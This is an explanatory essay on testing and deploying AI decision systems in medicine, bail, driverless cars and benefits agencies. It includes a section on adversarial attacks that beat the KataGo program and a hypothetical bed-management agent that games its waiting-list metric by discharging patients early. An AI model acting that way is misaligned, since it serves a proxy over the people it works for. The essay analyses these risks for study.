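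The trial checked the system's results against correct answers supplied by an expert reading centre, but didn't compare it with the doctors it might replace. The system passed an absolute threshold, so we can't conclude from the trial that it was better than an eye specialist. But many patients never go to a specialist, so their realistic alternative is no eye examination. For them, a system that finds 87% of cases is clearly an improvement.

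Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic can renew patients' existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, but not for controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class without them.

To support its application, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans agreed with doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is reassuring, but agreement with doctors can't show that a system is better than they are. If the doctors overlooked a dangerous interaction between two drugs, a system that also overlooked it would be scored as correct. The cases also came from urgent care, where patients arrive with new problems, while renewing a prescription depends more on noticing changes since the last one.

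### Bail and the missing outcomes

A judge deciding on bail has to predict what a person will do if released, and her prediction can be checked only if she releases him. The past cases used to train a program therefore include outcomes only for the people judges released, who may differ from those they jailed in ways the records don't show. For example, a judge might have jailed someone because of a threat he made in the courtroom. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

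*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), a study of New York City arrests, partly avoids the problem of not knowing how jailed people would have behaved if released. It relies on the fact that judges received similar cases but differed in how strict they were. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is known, and remove the ten the program considers riskiest, as if it had jailed them. The program and the strict judge have then each released 80 people, so the researchers can compare how the two groups behaved.

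The program chose better than the judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could cut failures to appear in court by about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42% fewer people without any more missed court dates. These overall estimates are less secure than the comparison between judges because they depend on assumptions about how some of the jailed people would have behaved if released. The results also come from a simulation, since no New York judge used the program.

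Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there must either release a person on a promise to return or require cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risks of release, and a formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation.

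Randomisation solves the problem of missing outcomes in a different way. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people are split at random into two groups of 1,000. Without the recommendation, the judge requires bail from 300 and releases 700, of whom 100 commit a new crime. With it, she requires bail from 320 and releases 680, of whom 90 commit a new crime. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have committed a new crime if she had released them all, but the number should be about the same in both because the split was random. If that number is N, she required bail from N − 100 of these people without the recommendation and N − 90 with it, which is ten more whatever N is. She required bail from 20 more people in total, so the other ten must be people who would not have committed a new crime.

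In the actual experiment, seeing the recommendation made no clear difference to how often the judge was right. Her decisions matched it 5.6 percentage points more often when she could see it, but she still went against it in a large share of cases.

The researchers also asked how the scoring system would have done without the judge. This is harder to determine because the system would have released some people from whom the judge required bail, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The researchers could calculate only the best and worst possible results. Within those limits, the system did worse than the judge. In particular, it would have required bail unnecessarily from more people. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

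The two studies could both be right, because they tested very different things. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible program on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Wisconsin system is a points score closer to Burgess's 1928 count. Kleinberg and colleagues also held the number of people jailed constant, whereas the Wisconsin recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Some of the unnecessary bail they recommended may therefore have come from the county's choice of cut-off rather than a poor ranking of risk, and a more lenient cut-off might have done better.

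The Wisconsin result comes from interim data on one county, but it is an exception to the pattern Meehl found, in which a formula usually did at least as well as an expert. A court that bought a scoring system because of that pattern, or because of the New York study, could get worse decisions than its judge was already making.

### Taking a record to a new place

Insurers must set a price before a driverless fleet has had any crashes in a new city, so they need to know how well its record elsewhere predicts its crash rate there. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) studied 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. These rates are much higher than injury rates because they include most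 crashes of any size.

Actuaries have a standard method for deciding how much to trust a city's own record:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average of all the cities

Z ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a city's record is longer and steadier. Phoenix had about 47 million miles, the most of the four cities, but its Z was only 0.46. Its estimate was 0.46 × 2.9 + 0.54 × 5.6, or about 4.4. So even in Phoenix, an insurer using this method would give more weight to the average of the cities than to the city's own record. For Austin, with 7 million miles, Z was 0.12.

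A city with no record is much harder. Jang measured how similar cities are in their roads, population and past crashes, and used this to predict Waymo's crash rate in places it might enter. For Miami the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a range of about 250 to one. For Denver it ran from 0.2 to 3.9. (The middle estimates were all lower than any rate Waymo has actually had in the four cities, so the width of these ranges is more informative than their centres.)

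Jang also hid each of the four cities in turn and tried to predict it from the other three. Using one average for every city worked very badly. Allowing cities to differ worked much better, but knowing which cities resembled each other didn't clearly help. Simulations suggested that finding out whether this knowledge helps would take about twelve cities.

A regulator's question is easier to answer than an insurer's, because she mainly needs to know whether the cars will be safer than local drivers. Waymo's advantage over people has varied less from place to place than its crash rate. By its own figures, it had 65% to 90% fewer injury crashes than people in all five places, even though the human rate in San Francisco was more than three times the rate in Phoenix. This is a good reason to expect its cars to be safer than people in a sixth city with similar streets and weather.

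The cars' record in these five places is a much weaker reason to expect the same results in Minneapolis in January. None of the five gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in it, by the cars or by people, and more miles in Phoenix won't show how the cars handle ice. The headache program's record is limited in the same way. If the program learned from adults at large city hospitals, its record there is some evidence about adults at another large hospital, less about a rural clinic with an old scanner, and almost none about children.

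## What testing can and cannot establish before deployment

Until a hospital switches on the headache program, or a company runs its first driverless taxis, it has no record of how the system performs in service. Both have to rely on tests, and how much testing they need depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has a fixed chance, r, of causing a death in each mile it drives. Its chance of driving one mile without causing a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without causing one is (1 − r)ⁿ. A car that causes no deaths in a test is probably safe, but a dangerous car might also get lucky. So the tester picks a confidence level, C, such as 95%, and makes the test long enough that a car with a death rate of r would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

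(1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − C

When r is small, this gives approximately

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is about 3, so the test must cover about 3/r miles. If r is the death rate per mile for human drivers, they would cause about three deaths, on average, over that distance.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are ten times safer would take ten times as long. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far less driving.

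| What the company wants to show | Miles without a failure |
|---|---|
| No more deaths than people cause | 275 million |
| A tenth as many deaths | 2.75 billion |
| No more reported injuries than people cause | 3.9 million |
| A tenth as many reported injuries | 39 million |

The required mileage also depends heavily on the confidence level. A level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, would cut the 275 million miles to 64 million, while 99% would raise them to 422 million.

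A 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as dangerous as people would pass the test only one time in 20, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being as safe as people. Many cars that are safer than people would also fail. Over 275 million miles, a car twice as safe as people would cause 1.5 deaths on average and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

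A company can plan a longer test of about 435 million miles that allows one death, but it has to choose this before it starts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, also uses the zero-failure rule to decide when test drives can stop. If the car fails, the company may not simply extend the test. If it could extend a 275-million-mile test to 435 million miles after one death, a car no safer than people would have two chances to pass and would do so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that figure.

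Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive if they caused some deaths, as real cars will. If a company's cars were 20% safer than people, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for the company to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer at all. If they were 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes a fixed human death rate, and that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

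Testing a single part of the car requires even longer distances. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) assumes that people cause at most one fatal crash per 250 million kilometres. It allows the AI that detects objects between a twentieth and a thousandth of that risk, because other parts can fail too and the car should be safer than a person. The rule then requires between 15 billion and 750 billion kilometres. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeated RAND's calculations with Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with what the tester believed beforehand, and still found the distances prohibitively long.

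Some of this testing is more feasible than it was in 2016, when Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that fleet, now covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it reached that pace only by deploying driverless cars on public roads, so these miles aren't evidence from before deployment. Even at this pace, 2.75 billion miles would take nearly 14 years. Before full release, a company can realistically show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but not that they kill fewer.

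### What aircraft engineers had already found

Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the RAND report cites neither of two papers from 1993 that had already reached the same conclusion about aircraft. Both papers concern software that must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. One of them, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), explains why this requirement isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

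In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forwards. Using data from a real program, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

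Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each repair tends to help less than the one before. Suppose a car mishandles 1,000 different situations, each of which arises once in 100 million miles, and its engineers fix each one after it first happens. After 100 million miles of testing, about 370 of the situations would not yet have come up. The car would be safer than at the start but would still mishandle a situation about every 270,000 miles.

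Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has worked for a time t₀ without failing:

chance of working for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. So a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has an even chance of driving another 275 million without one, and about a 9% chance of driving another 2.75 billion without one. To justify greater confidence, the company needs another kind of evidence, such as a long record with a very similar design.

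The headache program is easier to test than a flight computer because it can work through old scans much faster than patients arrive. If each test case takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figures imply that a system making one decision a day needs about 16 months of testing, while a system making ten a second would need 1.1 million years to show the same reliability.

But testing quickly doesn't help if the hospitals run out of suitable cases. To show that the program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 large bleeds, they would need about 3,000 scans of confirmed large bleeds, and the program would have to catch every one. At 1,000 large bleeds a year, that is at least three years of records. The test still wouldn't cover images from the scanner that the radiology department buys next year.

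### Testing every operating domain

The Guard rule proposed by Families for Safe Streets forbids a fleet to be worse than people in any single operating domain. Testing this is much harder than testing an overall average. For deaths, the zero-failure rule requires the fleet to drive far enough in each domain that people driving the same distance there would be expected to cause three deaths.

Suppose a company's fleet drives 200 million miles a year, 2 million of them in heavy rain. At the national death rate, people driving those 2 million miles each year would cause about one death every 46 years. The company would therefore need 138 years without a death to pass the test for heavy rain, or 69 years if rain doubled the human death rate.

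Real data become sparse just as quickly when divided by city and software version. Jang studied 648 Waymo crashes from four cities and three software versions, an average of 54 for each combination. Austin had only 74 crashes, about 25 per version, and most were minor. Jang also had to estimate the mileage in each city from Waymo's published totals.

Miller points out in Changing Lanes that a regulator with so little data could ban a whole fleet because of one unlucky crash in a small domain, or dismiss a real danger there as bad luck. The problem gets worse as the number of domains grows. Suppose she checks 20 domains and investigates any in which the cars do significantly worse than people at the 5% level. A fleet exactly as safe as people in every domain would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If she instead required a zero-failure test in every domain, a fleet ten times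 safer than people would have about a 0.2% chance of passing all 20.

In each domain, Miller would therefore count injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations, which are all more common than deaths. He also suggests that American states agree in advance on one list of domains and on how much data is needed to draw a conclusion about each.

Counting injuries makes the test for heavy rain practical. At Waymo's estimate of the human rate, people would have about 7.5 injury crashes in 2 million miles. The cars could pass after about five months without an injury crash. They could also pass with three injury crashes in just over a year, if the company had chosen the longer test at the start.

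Injury rates are a good substitute for death rates only if the two rise and fall together. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, but a self-driving car could have a different ratio. If it almost never hits anything but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed, it could cause few injuries and still have a high death rate. Traffic violations can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, but a regulator who counts them should check that the kinds she counts lead to harm.

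### Allowing a system to be slightly worse

Another way to shorten a test is to aim for a weaker conclusion. A *non-inferiority test* doesn't try to show that a new system is better than the old one, only that it isn't worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. For the headache program, the tester starts by assuming that

program's miss rate − doctors' miss rate ≥ margin

and looks for evidence strong enough to reject this.

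Suppose the hospitals randomly assign each patient to the doctors or to the program, and the true miss rates are 30 per 1,000 bleeds for the doctors and 20 for the program. To have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that the program is better, the hospitals need about 3,000 patients with a bleed in each group, which takes six years. If they only need to show that the program misses fewer than 10 more bleeds per 1,000 than the doctors do, they need about 750 in each group, which takes 18 months.

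In return, the hospitals risk approving a program that is worse than their doctors, since one that misses up to 40 per 1,000 is within the margin. This can be reasonable if the program has some other benefit, such as giving results much sooner. The Swedish breast-screening trial used this kind of test, and the other benefit there was that radiologists had far fewer scans to read. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) notes that choosing the margin takes clinical judgement as well as statistics. The hospitals should also compare each new version with the doctors rather than with the previous version. Otherwise the first version could miss 40, the second 50 and the fifth 80, and each would still be within the margin.

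Kalra and Paddock suggest that a test of this kind could reduce the driving a company must do, if people accepted cars that might be slightly worse than human drivers. Testing death rates would still take too much driving. By their formula, if the cars were really 20% safer and the margin allowed them to be 10% worse, the 11 billion miles would fall to about 5 billion.

### When the software changes

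All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but companies often update their software. A repair might fix one fault and create a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that testing alone can justify confidence in a repair only if the new version runs for a long time without a failure. Yoshida and Koopman similarly warn in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that major changes to a car's software tend to invalidate the safety evidence from miles it has already driven.

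Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a language model supplied by another company can change without notice, so a program built on it may no longer be the system that an assessor approved. A hospital could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model, but it would then miss updates that repair faults.

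Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be too strict, because some updates, such as a new message on the passenger's screen, hardly affect how a car drives. A retrained vision system, however, might affect every trip. Most updates fall between these, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

A company's record with earlier updates is some help. If n updates have all been safe and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe updates, that chance is 90%, which is encouraging but far too low for an update that goes to thousands of cars.

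Driverless cars seem to have improved through all these changes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American automated vehicles had about 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. They drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025, so total incidents still nearly doubled. The mileage is partly extrapolated, and the mix of companies and streets may have changed. Even so, the typical update probably doesn't make the cars more dangerous, though any particular update might.

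### What an average hides

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, and its officials get 1% of them wrong. A program gets 0.2% wrong on most days but 20% wrong on one day in a hundred, perhaps because another department has changed the format of its records.

| | Officials | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on an ordinary day | 100 | 20 |
| Errors on the worst day in a hundred | about 100 | 2,000 |
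| Errors over 100 days | 10,000 | 3,980 |
| Average error rate | 1% | about 0.4% |

If each mistake does the same harm whenever it happens, the agency should use the program despite its bad days, because it makes far fewer mistakes overall. For example, if every mistake delays someone's payment by a week, 3,980 delays are better than 10,000.

But the bad day matters more when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose staff can correct 300 errors a day before anyone suffers, and each remaining error leaves a family unable to pay its rent. The staff can then correct all 10,000 of the officials' errors, but the program's bad day leaves 1,700 families unable to pay. The officials are therefore the better choice, despite making more than twice as many errors. The same applies to a hospital with a limited number of surgeons, or to a city that can cope with a few blocked junctions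 but not with hundreds. Bad days also matter more if they tend to come at the worst time, such as during a storm, or if someone can cause them on purpose.

Testing can easily miss such a day. In a 30-day trial, the agency would have a 74% chance of not seeing one. If it saw none, it would have 300,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.2%, and an ordinary statistical calculation would make the program look almost certain to be about five times better than the officials. The calculation would be wrong because it treats the decisions as independent. A shared failure affects every decision made that day, so the trial gives the agency only 30 chances to see one, not 300,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a bad day, the agency would need a trial of about 300 days, however many copies of the program it ran each day.

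People also have bad days, but one person's bad day adds few errors to the total. If 100 officials each make 100 decisions a day, an exhausted official who gets 20 wrong instead of one adds only 19 errors across 10,000 decisions.

Having different teams build two programs and comparing their answers helps, but multiplying the two error rates can't show that the pair is safe, because the programs' mistakes are usually related. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs were more reliable together than alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently. One reason is that some cases are hard for everyone. If each program misses 2% of bleeds and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bleed only 0.04% of the time. But suppose a tenth of bleeds are faint, and each program misses 19% of those and almost none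 of the others. Each still misses about 2% overall, but both miss the same bleed 0.36% of the time, nine times as often.

### The Go programs

A system can also have an excellent record and a weakness that never shows up in ordinary use. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program learned to steer the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a closed ring. KataGo misjudges the danger to such a ring and can lose every stone in it. The strategy worked even when KataGo could examine up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned it and beat several of the best Go programs without a computer's help.

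In December 2022, KataGo's developers began trying to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions like those in the attack. They added more positions as players found new versions of the attack.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repair by training new attackers against KataGo's strongest version from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. Both versions still lost to them. One attacker beat the 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing. This trick worked less well when KataGo had more time per move. Human experts could also copy these attacks.

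Go players had tested KataGo in a huge number of games, but its record against strong opponents did not reveal that such simple play could beat it. The repair also shows that it can be hard to fix a general weakness by training it on examples of the last failure.

Despite these defeats, KataGo still plays better than people in normal games, and bleeds in hospital patients are not designed to fool the software that looks for them. The defeats matter most for systems that someone could gain from making fail. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a false benefit claim approved can use it on every copy of the program and sell it to others. The agency can learn very little about that risk from an ordinary error rate, so it should also pay experts to attack the program before criminals do.

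### School buses and floods

Waymo's cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses without anyone trying to make them fail, so the company recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. The injury figures did not reveal the problem, because a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone. The Austin schools discovered the pattern by recording violations, which supports Miller's case for counting them.

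One advantage of a shared failure is that a single repair can reach every car. If 3,000 people had been passing school buses, the police would have had to catch them one at a time. But regulators are still investigating whether Waymo's repair worked.

Yoshida and Koopman describe other robotaxi behaviour that crash rates can miss, such as driving into flood water or onto light-rail tracks. In one case, passengers waited an hour for help in a few inches of water. Yoshida and Koopman also complain that promised repairs have not always worked. Flooding is an especially worrying shared failure because one storm can put many cars in the same danger at once. A company might drive for months in dry weather without learning anything about how its cars handle floods.

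Companies have tried to deal with these unusual situations by finding them one by one, on the road or in simulation. Yoshida and Koopman think companies will never find them all, since new ones keep appearing. They would rather make sure that a car can recognise when it can't handle a situation, stop somewhere safe and call a person who can help. A tester could check this by showing the car situations that its designers left out of its training, without listing every situation it might meet. But a system that is confidently wrong, as KataGo was, won't call for help.

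### Releasing a system in stages

Since testing can't settle beforehand whether a system is safe enough, a cautious regulator can let a company deploy it on a small scale and expand only if the results are good. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share liability, along with safety rules that review boards revise on a fixed schedule.

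The first stage need not put anyone at risk. The hospitals could run the headache program on every new scan for several months while the doctors make all the decisions without seeing its answers. This would show how well the program works with current patients and equipment. The program could then make the decisions at one hospital, and later at the rest.

The benefits agency could limit the program to 500 decisions a day at first. On a bad day, the program would then make 100 errors and the officials handling the other cases would make 95, compared with 2,000 errors at full scale. But at full scale the program would prevent about 60 errors a day on average, compared with 3 in the pilot. A 300-day pilot would therefore allow about 17,000 errors that full-scale use would have prevented. That is a lot of errors to accept in order to avoid three bad days at full scale, unless those days do much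 more harm than their share of the errors.

Good monitoring can prevent most of the errors on a bad day. Suppose the agency spreads its 10,000 decisions over ten hours, and officials immediately recheck a random 5% of them and stop the program if they find three errors within an hour. On a bad day, they would find the third error after about 18 minutes, when the program had made about 60 errors. If they could then take over the remaining cases, the day would end with about 160 errors instead of 2,000. The rule would cause a false alarm on only about one in 250 ordinary days.

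Introducing an AI gradually catches faults early only when someone can quickly tell whether a decision was right. An official can recheck a benefit claim in an afternoon, but it takes years to find out whether a released prisoner will reoffend. When mistakes take a long time to appear, an agency has to expand the AI's use more slowly, because a fault could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed it.

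Regulators also need to decide in advance what results would make them stop. Medical trials have rules for this. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post from December 2025, quotes a neurosurgeon who wants driverless cars to spread quickly and compares them to a treatment so effective that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. It also quotes a co-author of a book on driverless cars, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. He doesn't accept the reply that people would have died on the roads anyway.

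That reply seems right about the numbers. Patients die in many good cancer trials, and doctors stop a trial if the new drug does worse than the old treatment, not as soon as anyone dies. But the critic's comparison is still partly persuasive, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part. This is a good reason to stop a road trial on weaker evidence of harm than a drug trial would need.

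Suppose the self-driving cars in a pilot program cover enough miles each month that human drivers would average three injury crashes, and the regulator suspends the program if the cars have eight or more in a month. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, she will suspend them wrongly about once every seven years. If they are three times as dangerous, she has about a two in three chance of catching them in the first month. With a lower limit, she would catch dangerous cars sooner but also suspend good ones more often, and each needless suspension sends passengers back to human drivers. It would often be better to suspend the cars only in the conditions where the problem arose, such as heavy rain.

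Decisions to expand need stronger evidence than decisions to stop. If a company can check its results every month and expand the first time they look good, it will eventually have a lucky month and expand. Drug trials deal with this by fixing the number of early checks beforehand and setting a stricter standard for each. A regulator could do the same, and could require new evidence after a major software update before the company expands its fleet again.

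A small pilot can't reveal problems that appear only at large scale. If ten robotaxis stop during a power cut, a few remote staff can help them all. In the San Francisco power cut, far more cars needed help at once. Each expansion is therefore a new test, even if the software hasn't changed.

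## When a more accurate system may have different aims

Staged release and monitoring are ways to find a system's mistakes. But a system can also do something its users would have forbidden without getting any fact wrong. Suppose the hospitals let an AI agent manage their beds and judge it by how few patients are waiting for one. It might predict perfectly how each patient will recover and still send people home a day too early, because that shortens the queue. The hospitals want patients to get well, and the agent's choices serve a different aim. (A system needs no desires to have an aim in this sense, which is just the outcome that its choices tend to bring about.)

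People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from their own. A financial adviser charges fees that the client would rather not pay, and a doctor spends less time on each case than the patient would like. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when an AI's aims are close enough to ours for delegation to make sense. Its answer depends on how accurate the system is, how well its aims match the user's (its *alignment*), and which options and problems it has access to (its *reach*). One co-author, Levinstein, works at the AI company Anthropic, though he did most of this research while on the University of Illinois faculty.

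### Delegating every decision

Suppose Alice is considering whether to let Bob, who stands for the AI, decide things for her. They have the same aims and differ only in what they believe. Alice *totally trusts* Bob if, whenever she learns that he expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she expects that too. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

Alice's E[X | Bob's E[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

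where E[X] is the value that someone expects X to have on average, and the vertical bar means "given that". Herrmann and colleagues start from a theorem that Dorst and others proved in 2021: Alice should be willing to let Bob make every decision exactly when she totally trusts him.

A medical example shows why a weaker requirement would not be enough. Suppose that whenever a program predicts that an operation will add at least four years to a patient's life, the doctors have good reason to expect only three. If a drug reliably adds four years and the program chooses between the two treatments, patients lose a year on average each time it picks the operation. The doctors therefore can't let the program make every choice, though they might still let it make some others.

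Total trust doesn't require Alice to copy Bob's estimates. In one of the paper's examples, two possibilities are equally likely. When the first is true, Bob gives it an 80% chance, and when the second is true, he gives it a 90% chance. He always gives the true possibility the higher chance, so he wins every even bet on the outcome, while Alice would only break even on average by guessing.

If Bob's aims may differ from Alice's, the condition gets much stricter. Let k stand for everything Bob believes and wants, u for how much Alice values the result of an action, and v for how much Bob does. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should let Bob make every decision exactly when, for any k he might have and any two actions a and b,

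if Alice's E[u(a) | k] > Alice's E[u(b) | k], then Bob's E[v(a)] > Bob's E[v(b)]

So if Alice learned exactly what Bob believes and wants, Bob would have to prefer whichever action she then preferred. And if Bob thinks one event is more likely than another, Alice would then have to think it at least as likely as the other.

The condition is this strict because "every decision" includes decisions designed to expose a disagreement. If Alice would choose a and Bob would choose b in some situation, someone could offer a choice between a and b that takes effect only in that situation. Bob would get it wrong, and no other decision would make up for it. The proof assumes that actions can be combined in this way and that Bob knows his own beliefs and aims. Hospitals never face most of these decisions, so the theorem, though a strong argument against putting an AI in charge of everything, is a weak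 argument against letting it read scans.

Another example in the paper shows how much easier it is to delegate one kind of decision. Someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Bob will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. Alice is sure that it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%, so she considers his forecasts far too cautious. If Bob decides for her and the price is between 40 and 60 cents, he will buy the ticket when it is going to rain and refuse it when it isn't, which is better than she could do. At any other price he will do what she would have done. She should therefore leave the decision to him, even though she would sometimes overrule him if she heard his forecast. For instance, if he said 60% and the ticket cost 90 cents, he would refuse it, but she would want to buy it because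 she would be sure of rain.

### A box that may hold a loss

To see the harm different aims can do, suppose a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice can open it and take the contents or leave it shut and get nothing. The average is 2, so if she decides for herself, she always opens it. Bob has better information because he learns one value the box does not hold before he decides. But his payoff from opening the box differs from hers by a fixed amount. He is equally likely to get 4 more than she does, perhaps because he earns a commission, or 3 less, perhaps because he finds opening boxes a chore.

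| What Bob learns | Alice's average if he opens | Bob shares her aims | Bob gets 4 more | Bob gets 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| It isn't 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves it |
| It isn't 8 | −1 | leaves it | opens | leaves it |
| Alice's average over all cases | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

If Bob shares Alice's aims, his information is worth 0.33 to her. If he gets 4 more for opening, he opens every box and his information doesn't help her. If he gets 3 less, he passes up boxes that are worth opening on average. Alice doesn't know which Bob she has, so she expects 1.92 (23/12) from delegating, slightly less than the 2.00 she expects from deciding herself.

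Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a score that subtracts gains from losses, so lower is better. They give Bob's total gains as 32/12, but the gains in their appendix table add up to 43/12. With the table's total, Bob scores −1.83 and Alice −2.00, so she should still decide for herself.

Smaller differences in aims would do no harm here. If Bob got less than 1 extra for opening the box, or lost less than 1.5, he would make the same choices as if he shared Alice's aims, and she would get the full 2.33. But if he got 0.9 extra, he would also open a box that was certain to leave Alice 0.5 worse off. So Bob's aims can be close enough to Alice's for her to sensibly delegate one decision to him, but not all of them.

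Alice might also be unsure whether Bob's aims differ from hers at all. If p is the chance that they differ in the way described above, delegating gives her

2.33 × (1 − p) + 1.92 × p

which is more than 2.00 as long as p is below 80%. She can accept such a high chance of misalignment because she has only 0.08 to lose and 0.33 to gain. If a misaligned Bob left her 3 worse off than deciding for herself, she should delegate only if p were below 10%. So a user can't judge whether an AI is aligned enough from the probability of misalignment alone.

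Whether Alice should delegate also depends on Bob's fee. In another example from the paper, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice leaves it shut because opening it would lose her $12.50 on average. Bob judges each sum by its square root, so his attitude to risk differs from hers, and he again learns one value that the box doesn't hold. His choices would earn her about $23 a box before his fee. Herrmann and colleagues set that fee at $50 and still conclude that she should delegate. That is a mistake by expected payoff, because she would lose about $27 a box. She should hire him only if he charges less than about $23.

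### What the system can reach

Bob can also be worth using because he has better options. In the paper's example of reach, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but two of the five boxes are available only to Bob. Each gets a random box from those available to them and opens it unless doing so would lose money on average.

| Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Choice | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
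| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | open | both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | open | both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | leave | both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | open | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | open | Bob |

Alice averages 0.67 a box and Bob averages 1.90, so she would gain by delegating to him as long as he kept less than 1.23 per box for himself. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she could gain even if Bob were trying to hurt her, provided that the worst of his options was better for her than the best of her own.

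Giving a system more options can also do harm, because options that are harmless when it shares its user's aims can be dangerous when it doesn't. Suppose Bob can also open a sixth box, which always loses Alice 10. If he shares her aims, he leaves it shut, and her average from his choices only falls to 1.58. If he earns a large commission for opening it, her average falls below zero, and she should keep to her own three boxes.

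The headache program can only label a scan. An agent with a doctor's password, an email account and internet access could do many things that nobody at the hospital had thought of. So a hospital that is unsure about a system's aims can limit what the system can do, though this also removes some of the good options.

### What the framework assumes

The theorems assume that both parties are perfectly rational, meaning that each has consistent preferences, updates its beliefs correctly and picks the option with the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues admit that AI systems built on neural networks may not meet this standard, because their preferences can be inconsistent or change with the context. They reply that delegation can only get harder when the system is opaque and erratic. That seems right for the theorem about delegating everything. It is less reassuring about delegating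 one kind of decision, because the case for that depends on predicting how the system will make those decisions, and a small change in its instructions might change how it makes them.

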